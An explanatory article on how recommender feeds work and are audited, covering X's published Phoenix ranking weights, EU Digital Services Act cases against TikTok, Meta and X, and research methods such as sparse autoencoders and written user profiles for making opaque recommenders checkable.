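The January repository was much smaller, with about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines, according to Paul in *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*. The difference in size somewhat overstates the change, since the older release also included code for other services, such as push notifications. But the new design is simpler. X (2026) wrote in the repository's introduction that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most of its rules of thumb.

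X's recommender now relies mostly on Phoenix, a transformer adapted from Grok. Phoenix uses a record of what the user has liked, replied to and shared to predict the probability of 15 actions for each candidate post. A value formula then combines these probabilities into a score. A post's score does not depend on the other candidates in the batch, so an auditor could test one post at a time if she had the full model.

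A programmer can follow this pipeline much more easily than the old one but will learn less from it about why one post ranks above another. In 2023, for example, anyone could read the multipliers that set the blue tick's effect. By 2025, X had removed them and passed the author's verification status to the ranking model instead. The tick might still raise a post's score, lower it or make no difference, and the code does not show which. Similarly, if Phoenix has learned that someone responds to angry posts late at night, that pattern is spread across the model's learned numbers and does not appear in the code.

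John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made a similar point in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). He argued that as more decisions move into neural networks, even X's own engineers lose sight of how they are made. Another researcher, Ruggero Lazzaroni, told Engadget that the earlier system had ranked posts by their actual numbers of likes and shares. That overstates the contrast, because the 2023 formula also used predictions from models that nobody outside the company could inspect. The central prediction was already opaque, and the rewrite removed the readable signals used alongside it.

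In May 2026, X added a small, trained version of Phoenix with two layers, which was a download of about 3 gigabytes. Researchers could run the retrieval and ranking stages on their own machines. They could study how a system of this design behaves, but not how X's much larger model would rank posts for a real user.

Updates came more slowly than X had promised. According to PPC Land, X's owner, Elon Musk, said in January that the company would publish new code every four weeks with notes for developers. That schedule would have produced five versions by mid-May, counting the first, but a copy of X's repository made after the May update contains only three.

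### The live weights

On 13 August 2026, X published the weights its feed was using, along with its filters and the code for training Phoenix. The release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, lists the main weights.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to the post | 20 |
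| Replying | 5 |
| Sending the post in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Some readers concluded that a single report would cancel 468 likes. The next day, X added a note saying that the weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to the number of people who have already liked or reported the post. On average, the predicted chance of a report is less than a thousandth of the predicted chance of a like, so the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

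With these weights, a reader can now score posts like the holiday photo and the council complaint. If likes, replies and reposts are the only actions and have the same probabilities as before, the photo scores 0.302 and the complaint 0.195. If Phoenix also predicts a 0.5 per cent chance that the user will copy the link to the complaint, the complaint rises to 0.295 and stays second. At 0.6 per cent, it rises to 0.315 and moves into first place. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the order depends on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in a prediction that nobody can trace.

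The August code also shows that many hand-written rules remain alongside the model. Each additional post by the same author gets a lower score multiplier, down to a minimum of 0.25, so that one account does not fill the feed. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. A separate rule moves some new posts by little-known authors up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. Certain safety labels keep a post out of non-followers' feeds but still let followers see it, which may explain why some authors' posts suddenly stop reaching new people.

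X has since changed the weights several times. Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "Not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. The penalty grew by 29 per cent, but the weight on a like rose faster, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty was equal to 86 likes in August and only 79 in December. Whether X became stricter about unwanted posts therefore depends on which other weights the penalty is compared with.

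Mick also found a gap much like the ones in the 2025 code. X now labels posts that fish for replies, and it describes a rule that gives such posts no credit for predicted replies. The public code is missing the last switch needed to activate this rule. Mick guesses that the switch is on but cannot confirm it.

### The case for openness and the case against

In 2023, Musk said that open code would let anyone "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". X had a broader aim for the August 2026 release. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company wants people to be able to judge for themselves whether the system is fair and whether it is limiting their reach. A new page in the app lets some users download a summary of the labels X applied to their accounts and posts over the past month. Keith Coleman,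 a vice-president at X, said the company would consider improvements to the code submitted by the public.

Musk's prediction has not come true for individual feeds, because nobody outside X has both the full-size model and a user's history. But the releases have revealed facts that black-box audits would have struggled to find, such as the multipliers for paying authors. Bekavac and Mayer argue that code and outside tests work best together. Researchers can use test accounts to show that a feed favours one kind of post, and the code can help them work out whether the cause is the sources, the weights or a special boost.

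Critics have doubted X's motives from the start. CSMaP's *Twitter's Transparency Theater* pointed out that Musk had dismissed the teams responsible for transparency and closed the data service that researchers relied on. Outsiders could then read some of the code but had lost a main way of studying its effects on people. Thickstun objected that the January 2026 release gave a false impression that outsiders could audit the system. X was then withholding the weights "for security reasons", so the August release answered part of the criticism. But Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University asked for the data on which X trains its model, because a model can pick up a bias from data even if the surrounding code is fair. X supplied artificial data instead, so anyone who trains Phoenix on it will get a different model from the one X runs.

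Readers of Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* raised the more basic objection that nobody outside X can tell whether its servers run the published code. Musk promised in July that independent reviewers would check this. When IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任* (2026) reported on the plan later that month, X had not named an auditor or explained how the check would work.

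Publishing the code also helps people who want to game the feed, a risk that Narayanan raised in 2023. Much of Mick's thread advises authors on which actions earn the most points. Ordinary readers benefit less, because knowing that a copied link counts for 20 points does not help someone see fewer posts that upset her.

### What the auditors ask for

Bekavac and Mayer list four things that would close many of the gaps they found:

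- for Grok, its prompts, its training objectives and its accuracy on each type of label
- the live values of weights and switches, including those X is testing on groups of users
- a list of the code that the feed really uses, with the rest marked or removed
- new releases whenever the live system changes

X has made some progress on the second and fourth with its 2026 repository, since it now publishes weights and updates them often. Grok's labels are harder to audit because a language model may label the same post differently from one run to the next. The conventional classifiers that Twitter used for abusive posts in 2023 return the same answer every time, given the same post and the same trained model. Even an auditor who had Grok and its prompts could run it on a post and get a different label from the one that kept the post out of people's feeds. In the 2025 code, the system labels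 each post once and stores the result, so auditors would also need a sample of the stored labels.

Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X to score the same posts twice, once with the author's blue tick and once without it, and to report the difference. That would show how much reach the subscription buys, even if nobody could explain how the model arrived at either score.

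## Have audits and disclosure laws changed what recommenders do?

X published its code by choice, but the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires the largest platforms to explain their feeds, assess the harm they could do and pay for audits. By December 2026, the act had produced a lot of paperwork and some changes to menus and settings. The clearest change followed a court case in the Netherlands, where Facebook and Instagram users can now keep a feed that isn't based on profiling. The European Commission has also accused TikTok and Meta of running harmful feeds, but those findings are still preliminary.

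### What the Act requires

| Article | What the largest platforms must do | How authorities have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain a recommender's main parameters in plain language, and make any choice of feeds easy to reach | Dutch courts enforced the rule on choice against Meta |
| 34 and 35 | Assess each year how their design could cause harm, and reduce the risks | Preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta in 2026 |
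| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit | Regulators draw on the published audits in a yearly review |
| 38 | Offer a feed that does not use profiling | Dutch courts enforced it against Meta |
| 40 | Give researchers access to data | A fine on X, and preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta |

None of these articles requires a model that people can understand. A company can use a huge neural network and still comply, provided it describes the main inputs, manages the risks and offers an alternative.

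The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, reviewed the risk reports and audits of 23 platforms and two search engines in July 2026. It warned that recommenders designed to maximise engagement may lead to compulsive use. Under the Act, the Board is supposed to identify best practices for reducing such risks, but its first two yearly reviews only described what companies said they were doing. The Board declined to call any measure "best" or even "good", so platforms could not learn from either review which safeguards work.

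### What the risk reports measure

TikTok's 2025 risk report covers "Concentrated Content", meaning runs of similar videos that may harm people even if each video follows the rules. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok grouped this risk with long sessions, social comparison and dangerous challenges, and rated the group as a whole medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. These ratings don't show how often someone who watches one video about dieting goes on to see 20 more.

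TikTok's main safeguard is dispersion, which breaks up runs of videos on certain themes. The report does not state how much repetition TikTok allows. To support the medium rating, the company gives the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that the rules permit, so TikTok could remove every forbidden video and still show someone 50 permitted ones about loneliness in a row. TikTok also reports that 2.6 million people in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords, but does not show whether the filters worked.

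Platforms have better measurements than these. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares TikTok's and Meta's EU reports with internal documents that emerged from US lawsuits in which states, school districts and families accuse the companies of harming minors. One set of TikTok figures shows how many users had each screen-time tool switched on between January 2024 and January 2025.

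| Tool | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Reminder of a daily time limit, on by default | 77–91% |
| Prompts to take a break | About 1.5% |
| Sleep reminders | 0.7–1.8% |

TikTok had also tested its tools in a randomised trial, where they cut minors' use by about 10 minutes a day on weekdays and 15 at weekends. According to the plaintiffs, managers had accepted the tools on condition that they reduced the time minors and heavy users spent on the app by no more than 5 per cent. That limit is 12 minutes a day for a teenager who spends four hours a day on TikTok.

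These documents come mostly from the plaintiffs and their experts, and the companies have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence. Much of the data covers only American users, and some of it is several years old. The documents contain more about screen-time tools than about ranking. Still, they show that TikTok could have reported a safeguard's effect in minutes of screen time, whereas its EU report mostly gives counts of removals and users.

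### What the Commission has enforced

| Date | Company | Subject | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | TikTok and Meta | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary findings |
| 5 December 2025 | X | Blue tick, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | Fine of €120 million |
| December 2025 | TikTok | Advertising archive | Binding commitments |
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings |
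| 10 July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary findings |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | Repeated recommendation of similar videos | Preliminary findings |

The fine on X was the first under the Digital Services Act, and none of its three grounds concerned ranking. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission objected to the paid tick because it deceived users and exposed them to scams. The Commission did not base the fine on the extra reach that X's 2023 code gave paying accounts. IRIS Merlin's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X had 60 working days to propose a remedy for the tick and 90 to fix its advertising archive and researchers' access. Because the fine did not concern ranking, it is unlikely to explain why X published its live ranking weights the following August.

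Two of the other cases also concern what outsiders can see. Slaughter and May's *TikTok and Meta found to have breached DSA* describes preliminary findings that TikTok's and Meta's procedures left researchers with partial or unreliable data. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) reports that TikTok settled a separate case about its advertising archive by making binding commitments.

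The cases on addictive design deal more directly with the feed. The one against Meta covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the European Commission wrote that Meta had disregarded information about how long minors used its apps at night and that its time-management tools were easy to dismiss. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Only the last of these would change what the recommender maximises rather than the interface around it, and none would require a simpler model.

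The November case is about how TikTok ranks videos. The more someone watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok's feed recommends. The Commission believes this repetition can harm people even when each video is legal and seems harmless. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials described the case as the first in which EU regulators directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

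The Commission also found that, of TikTok's remedies, dispersion is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and pressing "Not interested" stops working after a while. An earlier audit had found that explicit feedback removed the extra cooking videos from a TikTok feed. Both results could be right if the effect of feedback fades, or if the system recognises cooking videos more easily than sad ones.

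Officials want TikTok to rely more on what people say they want to see and less on signals such as how long they watch. This would change the system's inputs and goal, but the system would still need a capable model.

The investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". A regulator was therefore able to build a case even though the model was opaque, but this took two and a half years and required powers that no ordinary auditor has. The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how good the evidence is.

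TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the case against Meta contestable and the announcement largely strategic and symbolic. Companies can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

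### Keeping a feed that does not profile

Article 38, the rule on non-profiling feeds, is only 57 words long (EU DisinfoLab, *David vs Goliath in the DSA era*), and platforms and campaigners have disagreed about what counts as a real choice. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* found limited access to such feeds on Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat. In April 2025, the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator about Meta's version of these feeds.

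In September 2025, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how Facebook and Instagram switched users who had chosen a non-profiling feed back to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that moving around an app is not a decision to return to profiling, and that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue". It ordered Meta to remember users' choice and make the option easy to find, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

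The court had treated the matter as urgent because of the Dutch election on 29 October. But an appeal court suspended the order until the end of December, and Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, more than two months after the vote. About 4 per cent of users had to wait until at least mid-March because Meta was still fixing technical faults.

Meta dropped its challenge to the finding of a breach from the appeal, but plans to contest it in full proceedings. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (10 March 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of disobeying them instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

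Bits of Freedom won only part of its case. The judges accepted that a small downward arrow on Instagram is a clear enough sign of a menu. They did not consider the group's complaint that people who choose a non-profiling feed lose useful functions, because the group had not attached a claim to it. So Meta might still be able to discourage people from using that feed by making it less convenient, even though it now has to remember their choice.

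The orders protect only Dutch users. Fabbri notes that the Commission had not yet explained how platforms elsewhere should design the choice, and Meta argues that European regulators, not national courts, should decide the matter. In May, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.

A feed without profiling is also not always in time order. When TikTok introduced its non-profiling option in response to the Act, the main feed for users who chose it showed videos that were popular locally and around the world, according to Digital Watch's *TikTok adapts to EU regulations*. Only the feeds of followed accounts and friends were in time order. Users who opt out avoid a system that learns their weaknesses, but their main feed still favours videos that are already popular.

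It is unclear how many people use these feeds. In August 2025, the Commission invited bids for research on how often people change their recommender settings, including switching to a non-profiling feed. About a quarter of participants in the experiment on X were already using the time-ordered tab when it began, but this is only a rough clue. They were volunteers, and X displayed the two tabs side by side, so the share is probably much lower where people have to look for the option.

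### Advertising notices in Germany

The Act also requires platforms to tell people why they are seeing an advertisement and to keep a public archive of the advertisements they run. Researchers can compare these explanations with the archive, which makes advertising a good test of whether disclosures are accurate.

Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, in *A Year Under the DSA*, analysed 48,511 "Why am I seeing this ad?" notices from people in Germany who had installed a browser extension. Of these, 38,011 came from Facebook and 3,500 each from Instagram, YouTube and X. The researchers sorted the reasons given into types, such as location, age or past behaviour, and checked them against the public archives. They also bought ads on some platforms so that they knew the true targeting.

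Facebook and Instagram gave the most detailed notices. YouTube's notices were mostly generic, and the purchased advertisements showed that these notices left out some of the criteria used. Some notices on X stated only that the reason was not available.

Meta's archive listed only demographic and location targeting, though a third of the explanations on Instagram referred to interests or behaviour. Google, which owns YouTube, left 46.5 per cent of the targeting details that users saw out of its archive, and X left out 28.9 per cent. All the archives attributed every targeting choice to the advertiser, even where the experiments showed that the platform's system had made it. Someone investigating why an advertisement for diet pills reached anxious teenagers could therefore blame the advertiser for a choice the platform made.

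A simpler model would not necessarily fix these disclosure failures, because Google knew which criteria the advertisers had selected but disclosed only some of them.

### Simpler feeds for minors

Some laws restrict the feed itself instead of requiring companies to describe it. In 2024, California and New York passed laws that stop platforms from showing under-18s a feed selected using data about them, unless a parent consents. Platforms can still show minors posts from accounts they have chosen to follow. The laws limit the data a feed can use but do not require its model to be understandable.

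NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged California's law as a restriction on free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block the rule on feeds but blocked a separate rule on displaying like counts. The court reasoned that some feeds may express a platform's own views while others only respond to users' behaviour, so it could not decide the free-speech question for all feeds at once. In New York, the attorney general published draft regulations in September 2025, and the rule takes effect 180 days after the regulations are completed.

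The European Commission proposed a KIDS Act in September 2026. Martin reports that it would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, an idea officials took from the TikTok investigation. The rule's effect would depend largely on how courts read "solely". If a platform that ranked by viewing time added a survey answer with a tiny weight, it would no longer rely solely on engagement, but its feed would hardly change.

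Such laws may not help minors as intended. When researchers gave adults time-ordered feeds on Facebook and Instagram, the adults spent less time on those platforms but more on YouTube and TikTok. A law that covers every large platform would leave minors fewer alternatives, so it could work better than the experiment suggests.

### Has any of this changed what people see?

The Act has changed what companies publish and some of their designs. The European Commission credits it, for example, with getting Snapchat, Google and Meta to stop letting advertisers target minors. It is hard to know how many of these changes companies would have made anyway, since they also faced lawsuits and bad publicity. The Dutch case is much stronger evidence that the Act caused a change, because Meta fought the order, complied under threat of a penalty, and did so only in the Netherlands.

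Neither the fine on X nor the Dutch rulings came with a measurement of whether people were better off afterwards. The Commission's findings on TikTok concern whether its present safeguards work, so they don't show whether its feed has become safer since the Act. The German notices from Facebook go back to 2017, so researchers could use them to check whether explanations improved after the law, but not whether the advertisements became less manipulative.

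TikTok has been able to measure the effect of a safeguard directly. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10 per cent of its users. Comparing these users with everyone else could show whether the changes reduced such exposure. The comparison would not measure the law's effect, because the group already existed in February 2022, before the Act applied. The method also has a serious drawback, since people in the control group go without the protection. One of them was a 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022 after the feed had shown him videos about sadness and suicide.

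The Dutch ruling made it possible to estimate the new design's effect without harming anyone further. Meta could measure how much the share of people using a non-profiling feed changed in the Netherlands after January 2026, and subtract the change over the same months in Belgium, which kept the old design. Suppose use rose from 1 to 4 per cent in the Netherlands and from 1 to 1.5 per cent in Belgium. The new design would account for about 2.5 percentage points of the Dutch increase, if nothing else had affected the two countries differently. The 4 per cent of users who got the changes late would be an even better comparison group if Meta had picked them at random.

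The same data could show what happened to people's feeds, though the average effect would probably be small. If the extra 2.5 per cent of users each saw 40 per cent fewer posts of some harmful kind, the average across all users would fall by only 1 per cent. A regulator who looked only at that average might conclude that the ruling had achieved nothing, even though the people who had wanted the non-profiling feed saw a large improvement. Making that feed the default would reach far more people, as TikTok's time-limit reminders did, but many of them would rather have kept their old feed.

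Meta has the records for this study, and the Commission can demand data from the company. If the Supreme Court rules for Meta and the company restores the old design in the Netherlands, researchers could also test whether people who had kept a non-profiling feed for months still choose it when they have to do so each time they open the app.

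## Can an opaque recommender be made checkable without simplifying it?

A company can keep a neural network that nobody can follow and still let people check some of what the recommender does. The table lists five ways to do this, each of which checks something different. None lets a person trace a recommendation all the way through the model.

| Method | What someone can check | What stays hidden |
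|---|---|---|
| Publish the value formula and control changes to it | Which actions the platform rewards, and how much | Why the model predicts that a user will take an action |
| Inspect the model after training | Which themes the model has learned | Whatever the inspection tool misses |
| Base recommendations on a written profile | What the system has recorded about a user's tastes | How the model uses the profile |
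| Compare groups of users over a long period | Whether a feed leaves people better or worse off | The cause, and the effect on any one person |
| Prove which model ran | Whether the platform uses the model it committed to | Whether that model is harmful |

### Publishing and governing the formula

X has published its live weights since August 2026 but keeps its full-size model private. A published weight means little if the predictions it multiplies are wrong. If a reply has a weight of 5 and the model predicts twice as many replies as posts get, the effect is the same as a weight of 10 with accurate predictions. Retraining the model could therefore change what the feed rewards, by accident or on purpose, without changing the public formula.

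An auditor could catch this without understanding the model. She would take all the posts that the model gave about a 2 per cent chance of a reply and count how many got one. She would need to repeat this for different kinds of posts, because a model can be right on average while overestimating replies to angry posts and underestimating replies to calm ones. The platform would have to store and share its predictions, but it would not have to share the model or anyone's full history.

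Governing the formula means keeping a record of who changed each weight, when and why, and perhaps requiring approval for large changes. If Facebook had published such a record, outsiders would not have needed a leak to learn how much weight it gave reshares.

This approach works only if the recommender has a separate formula. Netflix's GenPage has none, so Netflix could publish only the rewards it used in training. Outsiders would not know how closely the network's choices followed those rewards.

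### Looking inside with a sparse autoencoder

Many recommenders describe each user by a list of learned numbers called an embedding. No single number stands for a taste such as horror films, because the model spreads each taste over many numbers and uses each number for many tastes. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list in a more readable form. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to four kinds of recommender in these steps:

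1. They ran the finished recommender on its users and saved the embeddings, each with 64 numbers.
2. They trained the autoencoder to turn each embedding into a list of 1,024 numbers, of which only eight could differ from zero, and then to rebuild the original 64 from those eight.
3. For each of the 1,024 positions, or units, a language model read the items that activated the unit most strongly and wrote a label.
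4. The language model then used the label to predict whether the unit would be active in new cases.

If x is the embedding, z the longer list and x̂ the rebuilt embedding, the second step is

z = TopK(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Vz + b

TopK keeps the eight largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the tables W and V and the list b to minimize the error ‖x − x̂‖². Because only eight units can describe each user, the error is lowest when each unit captures a pattern that many users share.

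Some labels were very specific, such as gluten-free baking mixes, *Star Trek* and Korean pop. The recommenders had learned these groupings from records of who chose what, without using titles or descriptions.

Depending on the recommender and dataset, though, only 9 to 23 per cent of the labels gave the right prediction in at least 80 per cent of the new cases. Some of these may have succeeded by chance, because each label was tested on just ten cases, five with the unit active and five without, and random guessing would get eight or more right about 5 per cent of the time. Three experts rated 100 of the better labels and gave them an average of 3.89 out of 4 for relevance, but they did not rate the rest.

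The rebuilt embeddings also lost information. When Wang and colleagues ran one recommender, SASRec, on them, its ranking score fell by 7 per cent on films, 9 per cent on groceries and 24 per cent on music. Users would not be affected, because the platform would keep the original embeddings and use the autoencoder only for inspection. But an auditor who read the units would miss part of what the recommender uses.

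Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, tried to close this gap. They passed the rebuilt embeddings back through the recommender and penalised the autoencoder for any change in the recommender's predictions. A heavier penalty brought the recommendations closer to the originals, but beyond a certain point it made the autoencoder's units harder to read.

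The method also works better on some recommenders than others. In *From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026), an autoencoder with 32 active units preserved 97 per cent of the accuracy of ELSA, a compressed relative of EASE, but it worked much less well on Mult-VAE, the neural network that EASE rivalled in Steck's tests. The units also matched some ideas better than others. James Bond and Quentin Tarantino had distinctive patterns of units, whereas the tag "boring" had one of the least distinctive. An auditor looking for manipulation might want to know whether the model has learned which videos keep lonely people watching, and the pattern for that idea may be similarly indistinct.

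A label shows only that a unit and a theme occur together. Someone has to change the unit to find out whether it affects recommendations. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) found units associated with women's products in a recommender trained on Amazon fashion data. Changing those units altered the mix of men's and women's products but left most of each recommendation list the same. An auditor with access to the model could use the same test to look for gender stereotyping.

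A company could also use these units to push products. Arviv and colleagues raised the value of one unit in Bob Dylan's embedding, which moved him into the top 30 recommendations for metal fans who had shown no interest in him. If a platform sold this kind of promotion, a listener would see only an unexpected suggestion.

### Can an explanation differ a little from the model?

Rudin objects that no separate explanation can match an opaque model everywhere, because an explanation that did would be equivalent to the model. An explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a reader usually cannot tell which. Defenders of explanations can reply that a small error is acceptable if someone has measured it.

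Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a way to measure how accurately an explanation describes a model. If an explanation correctly describes how each input affects the model, adding up those effects should reproduce the model's predictions. They built predictors this way from several kinds of explanation and tested them on new cases from datasets on subjects such as diabetes, spam and wine quality. The table gives each predictor's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

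| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Interpretable model: a sum of curves, one for each input | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs | 0.895 |
| Built from LIME, which fits a weighted sum around each case | 0.845 |
| Same prediction for everyone | 0.500 |

The SHAP predictor comes close to the opaque models, which supports the defenders. But the interpretable model comes slightly closer, and it needs no separate explanation. If a difference of 0.017 is too small to matter, a company could use the interpretable model and avoid Rudin's objection altogether. Selbæk and Hammer trace the difference to interactions, which are effects that depend on a combination of inputs. Explanations that give each input a separate effect leave interactions out, so if the difference does matter, they omit what makes the opaque model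 more accurate.

An average can also hide a serious error. Suppose a video app predicts that people will watch a video about break-ups for 30 seconds longer than usual, but only after midnight. Five per cent of videos are about break-ups, 10 per cent of viewing happens after midnight, and the two are unrelated. The best explanation that treats the inputs separately would add 3 seconds for break-up videos and 1.5 for late viewing. If the app's predictions also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, this explanation could still account for 99 per cent of the variation. But in the one situation where the app exploits a weakness, it would show an effect of 4.5 seconds instead of 30.

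A small difference can be acceptable if someone has measured it in the cases that matter. An auditor worried about late-night viewing should test the explanation on late-night viewing. She should also choose her scoring method carefully, because Selbæk and Hammer found that some established quality measures gave a deliberately damaged explanation a better score than the intact one. Their results come from tables of data with at most 57 inputs, and a recommender that uses long viewing histories probably relies more on interactions between inputs.

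*Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) describes two simpler tests for explanations of single recommendations. One removes the features named in the explanation and checks whether the item drops off the list. The other keeps only those features and checks whether the item stays. For example, if the explanation for a recommended film cites two earlier films, the platform could delete both from a copy of the user's history and run the model again. Only someone who can run the model can do these tests, but a platform could publish how often its explanations pass.

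### A profile in ordinary language

Another approach replaces the user's embedding with text. Ramos and colleagues introduced one such system in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024). A language model reads a user's past reviews and writes a short profile, which might describe a taste for light-hearted romantic comedies. A second language model reads the profile and a film's title, and predicts how the user would rate the film. The user can read the profile and correct it.

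The original results suggested that this reduces accuracy only slightly. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, confirmed them on Amazon film reviews, where the typical error was about 3 per cent larger than with matrix factorisation, an opaque method. But the original ranking test only required systems to order films a person had already chosen. Mamie and van den Bergh added a harder test, in which each system had to find the one film a person had chosen when it was mixed with 99 they had never reviewed.

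| System | Typical error in predicted rating | Average position of the chosen film (1 is top, 0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Written profile | 0.952 | 0.542 |
| Matrix factorisation trained on ratings | 0.925 | 0.547 |
| Same popular films for everyone | 1.505 | 0.697 |
| Matrix factorisation trained to rank | Not applicable | 0.806 |

The written profile did barely better than chance and much worse than showing everyone popular films. The system was trained only on films that people had chosen to review, so it had no examples of films that did not suit someone. It learned which people give high ratings and which films receive them, but very little about which people like which films. Matrix factorisation trained on ratings did almost as badly, so the problem seems to be the training target, not the use of text.

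Editing the profile had little effect on the recommendations. The researchers replaced a profile about romantic comedies with one about crime thrillers and had the system score 330 romance, action and crime films. Predicted ratings rose by roughly the same amount, about 0.07, for all three genres. The share of crime films in the top 50 rose only from 28 to 30 per cent. A user of this system could read an accurate description of her tastes, edit it, and still get almost the same films.

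Other systems respond to edits, but not always in the right direction. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) added a sentence to people's profiles asking for more or fewer films with a particular feature, such as a genre or one of 75 content warnings (for example, that a dog dies). The table shows the change in the probability that a film with that feature ranked above a film without it.

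| How the system ranks films | Request for more | Request for less |
|---|---|---|
| A language model scores each film | +4.8 points | −2.7 points |
| By how similar the film's description is to the profile | +6.4 points | +4.7 points |

The similarity method gave people more of what they had asked to avoid, probably because a profile that mentions dying dogs, even to rule them out, resembles descriptions of films with dying dogs. This is a serious fault in a control meant for people who find such films distressing.

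Written profiles can also make recommendations less varied. In *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, Sabouri and Hamidian (2026) used data from a working streaming service to compare written profiles with numerical averages of what people had watched. Which did better depended on a person's viewing habits. Written profiles led to more recommendations of popular titles and covered much less of the catalogue, which would probably be worst for people with unusual tastes.

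A mixed design may reduce these drawbacks. *TEARS* (2024) aligns a written summary with an opaque embedding, and it made better recommendations than the neural networks its developers compared it with. Editing the summary changed the recommendations in simulated tests, but the developers did not test this with real users. However, any system that keeps an embedding could use information that is not in the summary. Users can be sure they have read everything the system uses about them only if the summary is its sole source of personal information.

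Even then, she would not know what the system does with the profile. If it shows that she watches more when she is lonely, the system could use that to suggest something comforting or to keep her up until three in the morning, depending on what it maximises.

### Long-running comparison groups

A platform can also learn how its feed affects people without inspecting the model. It can randomly assign some users to a different feed for a year or more, then ask both groups whether they are glad they spent that time on the feed and what they would like to see. To measure shifts in preferences, it could offer both groups the same list of videos from outside the feed and compare their choices. Random assignment allows a comparison that no individual user can make, but it shows only the average effect.

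Large platforms have enough users to detect small differences between groups with a survey. If 60 per cent of one group and 58 per cent of the other were glad of the time they spent in the app, a platform would need about 9,500 answers from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If one person in 20 answers the survey, each group needs about 190,000 people. Instagram's seven-day tests include far more people than that.

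Keeping track of people who leave is harder. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 people, of whom 600 are glad of the time they spend on the app and 400 are not. If one feed annoys 200 of the dissatisfied people so much that they delete the app, 75 per cent of those who remain will be glad, compared with 60 per cent in the other group, and the worse feed will look better. The researchers therefore have to survey everyone they assigned, including those who left.

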